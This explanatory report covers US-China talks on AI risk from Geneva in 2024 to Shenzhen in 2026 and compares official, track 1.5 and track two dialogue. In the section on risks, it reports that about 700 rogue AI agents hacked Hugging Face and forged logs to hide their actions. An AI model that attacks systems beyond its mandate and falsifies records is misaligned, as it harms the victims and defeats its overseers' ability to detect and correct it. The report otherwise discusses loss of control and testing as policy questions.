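# Who should define and check AI risk between the United States and China: official talks, track two dialogue and technical experts

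## Official US-China talks on AI since 2024

The United States and China began official talks on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Official talks, or track one, are meetings between serving officials who speak for their governments and can commit them. Scientists, former officials and company staff from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call track two dialogue. The official talks lapsed for about two years and resumed in 2026 under President Donald Trump, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. By early December 2026 they had produced an agreement to keep talking and a plan for a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious AI incidents. In November 2024, the White House had also announced that the two countries' leaders wanted people to keep control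 over the use of nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments are talking about

The talks mostly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, and many can also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares evaluations to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, but points out that the comparison has limits. Developers update a model after release, and users discover abilities that nobody had tested for. Tests in both countries also lack common standards. One widespread method is red teaming, in which a group of people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before release.

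Cyberattack is the most immediate of the risks under discussion. By May 2026, Singer writes, the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks at scale. Biological misuse means using a model's expert help to make a dangerous pathogen. Nuclear misuse covers similar help with nuclear weapons, though the two governments have so far publicly addressed a different nuclear danger, which is letting a machine decide whether to launch.

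Loss of human control means that an AI system does things its operators did not ask for and cannot easily stop. This is no longer a purely theoretical worry. Chen (2026) reports in the Reuters article *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that in July 2026 nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. The last risk on the list is a military accident, in which an AI system misreads a situation or reacts faster than commanders can step in, and two armed forces end up in a fight that neither leadership chose.

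Trump explained the focus on these two countries in a television interview in May 2026, saying that other nations are in the AI race "but mostly it is the two of us". Singer's reason is that people can misuse a model anywhere, whether a company built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen, so neither government can contain the danger alone. Efforts in wider forums have also gone badly. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI rule-making, which Washington has never endorsed. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Talks between two governments cannot replace a global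 arrangement, and Singer concedes that some remedies, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide. But the United States and China have jurisdiction over most of the important AI companies.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following an understanding that Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had reached near San Francisco the previous November. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, set out the main points of both in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected to American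 pressure on China's AI industry, including the export controls on advanced AI chips. Both sides wanted to keep talking, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no project or rules.

Accounts differ on who attended the talks. In Singer's account, Washington sent technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In another, both sides sent generalists. The details the governments made public, as Geopolitechs describes them, do not fully fit either account. China's lead was the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, a regional desk that manages relations with Washington and does not usually handle technical negotiations on AI. This fits Singer's account, but the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry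 also took part in supporting roles.

The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. These officials were specialists by portfolio, but the list of agencies does not show whether any of them had ever run an evaluation of a frontier model. The two sides had prepared for different conversations. China assigned the meeting to an office that manages its relationship with the United States, while the United States assigned it to offices that treat technology as a security problem.

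Singer concludes that the Geneva meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress. Geopolitechs is more positive, describing it as "setting up the table" at a time when relations were so bad that sitting down calmly had some value. Both judgements fit the facts, since neither side seems to have made a promise at Geneva that the other could later hold it to.

The only firm statement of that period came from the leaders, when Biden and Xi met for the last time at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. According to Geopolitechs' account of the White House announcement, both presidents recognised a "need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". Geopolitechs considers this the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

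The Lima sentence reserves one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, for people, which makes it more definite than most of what followed. But it does not define human control, so an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might count. It also gives neither government a way to find out what the other has built into its command system. Neither government gave up much by accepting it, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer control its nuclear weapons.

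The official talks then stopped. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments treated AI mainly as a dispute over chips and computing power. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in their direct engagement on AI safety.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI models had become much more capable, and the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results resembled Anthropic's own. Singer took this as a sign that concern about extreme risks was no longer confined to the United States, and urged the two presidents to start with a narrow conversation about how to test models for them.

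Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. American confirmation came from television interviews with Trump and Bessent. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, and that he wanted some but they were hard to impose while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He also counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

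Guo had spoken broadly about the development and governance of AI, while Bessent had in mind criminals and terrorists with access to a powerful model. The two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue but had not yet agreed, at least in public, on its purpose.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Chen's sources said that, during preparations over the summer, Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. It also wanted to complain about distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. The White House science adviser had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this to an Anthropic model. According to the same account, Chinese officials very much wanted the talks to happen and saw them as a major result for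 the coming summit of the two presidents.

Chinese officials' view of the risks was less clear. China's internet regulator had just publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", but a couple of weeks later the Foreign Ministry was pushing back against American companies' calls to slow down and warning against "fear-mongering", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. An unnamed senior official said the Treasury was in charge because Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were "the point guys on China".

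The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led for China, opposite Bessent and Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, is mostly about trade and mentions AI only in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism and named He and Bessent as the leads. The statement appeared in Chinese in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* and in English in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier, so the New York meeting was the first only within the trade channel.

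Chen's sources had expected talks only on AI. Instead, the two sides discussed AI alongside tariffs in the eighth round of trade consultations, and the Commerce Ministry said that follow-up would stay under the same mechanism. This brought AI to more senior officials than those who met in Geneva. It also put AI safety and economic grievances before the same negotiators in the week that Xi was asking for looser chip controls, which Roytburg describes as one of his main requests. Singer had argued in May that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States relaxes its export controls and China promises stronger safety measures. There is no public evidence that the two sides struck such a bargain in New York, but discussing AI and trade together makes one easier to propose.

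Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Trump sounded less interested. On the morning of 24 September, before the summit in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also." Hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that the two countries had the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". These descriptions of common ground hardly overlap, but Trump's had some basis, because earlier that month China had signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages new AI-specific rules. Xi could hold that position and also want talks on loss of control.

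Their governments' written texts are much closer. The White House released its version late on Friday 25 September in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's followed on Saturday as the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two passages one after the other, and they match almost clause for clause.

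| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
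| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the term for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, so the American usage sounds more dramatic than what it describes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The wording is a small matter, but a claimed agreement on a term is easy to check, and the Chinese text, which uses "AI" throughout, does not support this one.

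The difference between "by" and "in" could come from translation. Taken literally, though, a session in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. A Treasury spokesperson had said in early September that the two sides might meet in October. Both texts use the word "next", which suggests that both governments count New York as the first session.

Neither text mentions testing, nuclear weapons or any particular danger, and neither identifies who will attend. Berkowitz observed that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. After its eight points, the Chinese list also includes an agreement by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but that item does not mention AI.

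### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to maintain exchanges through the new dialogue, reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By late October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the presidents' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

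Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, when he addressed the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and of keeping people in command of the technology. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. The part about testing went beyond both September texts. It is close to what Singer had proposed in May, and it would require participants who know how to test a model.

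Bessent's speech also shows how much the American account of the subject had changed in six months. In May the focus was on keeping models away from non-state actors, in September it was on cyberattacks and incidents, and by November it was on testing before release. A dialogue could reasonably cover all three, but the agenda seems to have followed whatever worried the US government most at the time.

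Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. They talked for about an hour, with chip export controls still in dispute, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese readout, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout attributes this to Xi alone and records no agreement on AI, although elsewhere it records things that "the two sides agreed".

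American accounts of the same talks differ from the readout and from each other. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

The next day, Bessent claimed on CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him giving more than one version of the agreement. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of route and an order for spare parts. In the same sentence, Bessent narrowed this to say that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a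 human being involved". That covers the launch but leaves open what happens once an operation is under way, so a government could comply with this version while violating the first.

The claim rests on what Bessent said in that interview. Xi's general line about human control is compatible with it, but the Chinese readout does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent was in Shenzhen with the president, and the two presidents may well have said something of the kind to each other. Still, the claim is best treated as one official's report of a conversation, which gives it a lower standing than the 2024 Lima sentence that the White House published in its own name.

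It is not clear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the new dialogue, so the two governments may think the presidents' conversation there fulfilled the promise. The Chinese readout does not mention the dialogue, and Bessent's reported remarks of 20 November do not describe a session of it. By early December, no date, agenda or list of participants for a separate meeting of officials seems to have become public. Such a meeting could have happened without being announced, or been postponed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

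### Defining the risk and checking the promise

Even if Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate and both presidents meant what they said, somebody would still have to decide which military actions are "major" and whether a human who clicks "approve" has been meaningfully involved. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a "serious" incident and which models are dangerous enough to need testing before release. Officials have used such terms over two and a half years of talks without publicly defining any of them. Who should define the risk is therefore an open question, and it is partly technical, because a useful definition has to refer to something that people can observe or measure in a model.

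The other open question is who could check the promise. An agreed definition of human involvement would not let either government see how the other's commanders use their software. The official texts of 2024 and 2026 include no inspections, exchange of test results or outside judge. The September texts do provide for a channel for incidents, but it relies on each government to report on itself.

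## How official talks differ from track two dialogue

US and Chinese officials could settle what counts as a serious AI incident, because they can bind their governments. Scientists and former officials in track two dialogue might write a more precise definition, but neither government would have to use it. A third kind of meeting includes both groups.

The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* distinguishes official talks, track 1.5 dialogue and track two dialogue by who takes part. A track 1.5 dialogue brings together experts from outside government and serving officials who take part in an unofficial capacity. A track two dialogue has no government participants on either side. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) makes the same distinctions. Sun works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Chinese state media also use these terms, so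 the terms at least are not in dispute.

### Where the terms come from

The phrase "track two diplomacy" first appeared in print in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, an article in the winter 1981–82 issue of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. In it, Davidson and the American diplomat Joseph Montville (1981) wrote that Americans and Russians could talk constructively at several levels, on subjects that included arms limitation and covert action. The name came from numbering official diplomacy as track one and unofficial efforts as track two.

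The article described track two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that is "always open-minded, often altruistic". Montville quoted this passage 25 years later in *Track Two Diplomacy*. The second phrase expresses a hope rather than a definition, since a meeting is still unofficial if a scientist attends with a closed mind and a commercial interest. In 1987, Montville more exactly described track two as a process that helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions in private, without formal negotiation. He stressed that it is no substitute for relations between governments.

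Track two dialogue began before the term was coined. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021) traces it to workshops in which a scholar named Burton helped to resolve a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Burton asked the parties to analyse the dispute together and develop their own solutions, and he proposed none himself.

The standard modern book on track two dialogue is *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* by Peter Jones, a former official who runs an unofficial dialogue between India and Pakistan. According to Bell's review of the book, Jones defines track two as unofficial dialogues in which parties to a conflict, often with a third party's help, look for new ways to resolve it. But Jones doubts that any definition can cover every case, because no two dialogues work alike. Participants range from people with no official ties to serving officials "acting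 in their private capacity". Some dialogues prepare the way for negotiations, while others run alongside them or try to replace them.

The US-China dialogues on AI only partly fit Jones's description. They are private and often run for years, but they do not always have a neutral third party. For example, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and China's Tsinghua University jointly run one of the longest-lived dialogues.

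Jones offers a sharper test in an article for Canadian Government Executive, based on whether a government has sent and instructed the participants. Governments do both in back-channel diplomacy, although the meetings are quiet and at arm's length. Track two participants may be influential, but no government has sent or instructed them. USIP's guide blurs this distinction by noting that people often call track 1.5 and track two dialogues "back channel" diplomacy. Jones's narrower usage is better here because instructions show whose position a speaker is giving.

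A track two dialogue can also become official. Montville writes that the contacts that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began with an unofficial initiative by a Norwegian scholar. The contacts had become official diplomacy by the time the two leaders shook hands at the White House.

### Seven points of comparison

| Point | Official talks | Track 1.5 dialogue | Track two dialogue |
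| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may speak for the state | Serving officials, on instructions | Nobody; officials attend in a personal capacity | Nobody |
| Power to commit | Yes, within their instructions | None at the meeting | None |
| Deniability | Low | Partial | High |
| Access to secret information | Officials have it and their governments can authorise them to share it | Some participants have it but may not share it | Usually no current state secrets, but sometimes company secrets |
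| Freedom to explore ideas | Low | Moderate | High, unless participants defend official positions |
| Form of the result | Agreement, joint statement or separate official summaries | Press summaries and private reports to ministries | Convener's report, consensus text or private briefing |
| When relations break down | Either government can stop them at once | Can continue if officials may still attend | Usually continues if both governments tolerate it |

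Officials can commit their governments but often don't, as in Geneva in 2024. Governments still guard this power closely. Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799, after a private citizen named Logan had gone to Paris to discuss Franco-American relations with the French government. The law threatens up to three years in prison for any citizen who, without authority, deals with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. George Shultz recalls a milder form of the same worry in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. As secretary of state, he more than once told American diplomats to inform a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a track two initiative. He warmed to track two dialogue after leaving office because it let people explore a problem "without committing anyone to anything".

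Those disavowals worked because they were true. Deniability means that a government can credibly say an idea is not its own. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what such meetings produce. If a proposal goes badly or leaks, neither government has to defend it. But the other side cannot tell how much support the proposal has. A Chinese expert who likes an American expert's plan for sharing test results learns little about whether Washington would accept it. Deniability is also less than total when a ministry has quietly supplied the idea, or in a track 1.5 dialogue, where a government can disown what its official said but cannot easily deny that the official was there.

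Unofficial AI talks could also do harm by revealing secrets. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines two ways this could happen. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build systems with dangerous abilities, or they might reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. They could do the second by accident, by describing which research areas a company is funding, or on purpose, to build trust. Companies may fear the same disclosures from their own staff. Guest and Williams therefore recommend subjects that require little secret knowledge, such as lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming.

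Under that advice, participants can still discuss a good deal, including how to run an evaluation, but not the results for an unreleased military model. A government can authorise its delegation to disclose such results to the other side, whereas a private participant who knows them has no such permission.

On most other subjects, unofficial participants can speak more freely. Track two meetings commonly follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who joined several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, says in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that participants also feel no need to reach a public consensus. Serving officials also have less time. Edelman points out that they cannot spend 100 hours in dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question.

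But a free discussion is of little use if no official hears about it, which creates what Jones calls the autonomy dilemma. Retired senior officials can get the government to consider an idea, but they tend to think as the government does. Independent thinkers may have fresher ideas, but officials may not know or trust them. Xu and Sun saw the first half of this problem in the AI dialogues of the early 2020s, where most participants were foreign policy and military professionals and few came from AI research or industry.

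Documents from track two dialogues can look more official than they are. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a private organisation in New York, held its annual US-China dialogue in May 2026, just before the Beijing summit. *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* (Thornton and Sparkman, 2026) is the organisers' report on where participants agreed and differed. Participants in another dialogue, on the digital economy, met in Beijing for four days in October 2025 and issued the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). That agreement is between the former officials, academics and industry experts who attended. Much of the useful output from track two may never become public, because participants also pass ideas to officials in confidential memos and briefings.

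### What stopped in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and had strongly objected to the trip. On 5 August it published its response, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The full list, as CGTN (2022) carried it, had eight items. China cancelled three military channels:

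- talks between theatre commanders
- defence policy coordination talks
- meetings under an agreement on military safety at sea

It also suspended talks on climate change, as well as cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and illegal drugs.

All eight items on the list were dealings between the governments, and none were private dialogues. Beijing could show how seriously it took the visit by stopping work on climate change and drug trafficking, even though neither had anything to do with it.

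Sarah Beran, then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that American officials "floated some ideas" in track two dialogues, which were still open, about how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. They then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023.

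This is good evidence that unofficial contacts can outlast official ones, although it is one American official's account and does not show how much the track two stage contributed. It also shows a limit of unofficial contacts, since for about 15 months experts could discuss how the two militaries ought to talk but could not speak on their behalf.

Track two dialogue also depends on politics. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides to work. He said they can "buy time" but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. A dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could now interrupt the official AI dialogue too.

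### Hard cases

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. According to one of Chen's anonymous sources, Mundie was also an important go-between before the New York talks of September 2026, sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official dialogue. Those conversations were a back channel if American officials asked him to take the proposals to Beijing and bring back answers, but track two if he sought Chinese opinions on his own initiative. The public evidence does not show which he did, although "go-between" suggests a back channel.

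The label "official" or "track two" applies to each conversation rather than to Mundie himself, so he can carry an official message one day and chair a track two session the next. Doing both, however, gives Chinese participants some reason to hear his personal opinions as hints from Washington. That may make them listen more closely, but it also makes it harder for him to think aloud.

The International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee hosted the Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with the Asia Society, an American non-profit organisation. About 40 people attended. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) lists officials from Chinese ministries and local governments and experts from think tanks and universities. The American attendees were "figures from US strategic and business circles", including John Thornton, who co-chairs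 the Asia Society's trustees. The article's opening line refers to officials "from both countries", but its fuller description does not identify any serving American official.

This meeting was track 1.5 because serving officials took part without formally negotiating, and officials from one country are enough to qualify. The Chinese participants could report directly to the departments they worked for, while the Americans apparently had to find someone in Washington willing to listen. The host, the International Department, is a party body and not a ministry, which slightly complicates the classification. But the party directs the Chinese state, so Liu Haixing, who heads the department and gave the keynote speech, is for practical purposes a serving official.

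AI was a small part of the day. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists it among areas for cooperation, between healthcare and food security. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, attended and wrote on social media that the two sides had discussed AI guardrails. The reports mention no binding result, but they show how easily private opinions can sound official. The day before, the American delegates had met Wang Huning, China's top political adviser. Feng, citing Xinhua, reports that "the US side" agreed on the need to guard against risks such as those from AI. The phrase referred to a visiting delegation with no known authority to speak for the US government, though in an account of official talks it would mean the government itself.

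Many Chinese participants in track two work for state universities, so some Americans wonder whether they are effectively officials. One example is Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Edelman's counterpart in the dialogue with Brookings. According to CISS's *APEC Policy Dialogue on Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence for Innovative Growth*, Xiao also moderated discussions at an event meant to feed into the work of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. A professor does not gain authority to speak for China by drawing a state salary or moderating such an event, but would count as an official participant if given a government post or instructions from a ministry.

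Some definitions count a meeting as track 1.5 when private participants follow something close to government orders. Outsiders can rarely see such orders, though they can look up who holds an official post, so an American sitting opposite a Chinese professor may have no way of knowing whether the professor is following any. The sensible course is to treat the meeting as track two and assume that officials will hear what was said. Chinese participants could reasonably assume the same about meetings with Americans who have recently left the White House.

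A scientist from an American AI company who attends a track two dialogue is a private participant even if the company sells its models to the Pentagon, because a sales contract does not give the scientist authority from the government. The contract still affects what the scientist may know and say, since secrecy rules can apply on top of the company's own confidentiality rules. If the Treasury put the same scientist on its delegation as a technical adviser, the scientist would be taking part in official talks, even if only the head of the delegation could agree to anything.

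UN groups of governmental experts are official, because governments choose the members, who are usually officials and work under instructions. Edelman, who spent years involved in one on cybersecurity, compares them to track two dialogue because the experts try to anticipate where policy is going and look for common understandings, which governments can then adopt or reject. He is right that the results don't bind governments, but official meetings can also produce non-binding documents.

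### What Kimmel's panel expected

Shortly before the September summit, Jay Kimmel polled two groups for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Kimmel is a former American diplomat on a fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people involved in track two dialogues or AI safety work.

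Kimmel gave them twelve possible topics for official talks on AI safety, taken partly from an earlier research paper and partly from news coverage of the planned dialogue. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility was the chance that official talks could lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China talks fail. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

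Both groups thought cooperation on these topics was broadly valuable, but they differed much more on whether governments could achieve it. Among the former officials, only two topics scored above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding in Lima. The other was using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

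Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- reducing the risk that current or coming models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel suggests that the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. Neither government wants a terrorist group to use a chatbot to make a pathogen. The software idea is not on this list, despite the former officials' relative confidence in it. Kimmel recommends starting with a working group that shares information the governments lose little by disclosing, then moves on to closer technical cooperation.

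The gap between the groups has at least two possible explanations. Former negotiators have watched agreements fail. Kimmel recalls the 2015 promise that neither government would support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. That promise was short-lived and depended on judging the other side's intent. Such experience may make former negotiators realistic about AI, while track two participants may mistake a frank conversation among experts for something that governments could repeat. Or the former officials may be applying lessons from older disputes to a danger that frightens both governments more. The poll cannot show which group is right, because it measured expectations and not results.

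The sample is also tiny, at 13 people. Kimmel found the former officials through professional connections and the other group through connections and referrals, so neither group is a representative sample of its field. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. The finding that one group was more optimistic on nearly every topic is less sensitive to one person's rating than the ranking of any single topic, but it still applies only to the people interviewed.

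No panel of serving or retired Chinese officials took part. This matters most for the feasibility scores, because progress depends on both what Washington will offer and what Beijing will accept, and former American officials could only estimate the latter. Track two dialogues already bring together former officials and experts from both countries, and their organisers could put the same twelve topics to both delegations.

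## What track two dialogues on AI have contributed

In track two dialogues, American and Chinese experts have written glossaries of AI terms, compared their views of the dangers and drafted recommendations for their governments. Some participants also believe that years of these unofficial talks made possible the Lima statement of 2024, in which Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks probably made that statement easier to reach, but the public evidence does not show that the governments needed them to reach it.

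### The main dialogues and their results

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024. Only two focused on the safety of frontier models, according to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia counted at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. The count of eight includes track 1.5 meetings and is now two and a half years old. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues wrote in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that the number of track two dialogues had grown since 2023, so the total is probably higher today.

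Brookings and CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026. The American members include former officials such as Edelman and Ryan Hass, who worked on China at the White House, and many of the Chinese members are university researchers. Each side has published its own reports, including three on terminology. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* calls the results "parallel glossaries", in which each side explains what it means by a word without first agreeing on a joint definition. Members of both delegations have also published essays on military AI in a collection that includes Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

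The most recent work from this dialogue is about criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, raised the subject at one of the meetings. Chan then developed Kahl's remarks into proposals in *AI risks from non-state actors*, which Brookings published in January 2026 with responses from American and Chinese members. Chan wants the two countries to agree on what their models should refuse to help with in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Otherwise a terrorist whom an American model refuses to help could try a Chinese one, or the reverse, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The governments could also tell each other about people who have tried to misuse a model, including examples of what they typed. Finally, Chan proposes emergency lines for cases such as an attack that criminals have disguised as coming from the other country.

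Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese members, broadly agreed but said that cooperation should start with specific dangerous uses, proceed in small steps and avoid holding back economic development. Michael O'Hanlon, an American member, liked Chan's proposals but doubted that they would be enough, partly because laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than large weapons. In March, CISS published its own report on the subject, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). Although the members had discussed the problem together, neither their signed essays nor the Chinese report is a joint position.

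The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund and aims for a joint position. In their consensus text of October 2025, both delegations recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also called for official talks on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods", which would let each country use the other's results even though their tests differ. The participants thought this more realistic in the near term than a uniform standard.

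The delegates' most unusual proposal was a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading AI companies and safety experts, "not subject to bilateral pressures". Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, led the eight-member American delegation. The others came from investment, insurance, consulting, a trade association, a university and the National Committee. None worked for a company that builds frontier models, so the proposed dialogue would mostly involve people who were not at this one.

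The delegates also identified a problem of vocabulary. They wrote that the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security", does not correspond neatly to what Americans mean by AI security. They took the American term to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Concordia instead treats accidents and misuse mainly as matters of "safety" and reserves "security" for protecting AI systems from attack. Since even specialists who write about the translation problem do not agree on the English terms, two delegations of officials could easily misunderstand each other, and the glossaries seem to have a practical use.

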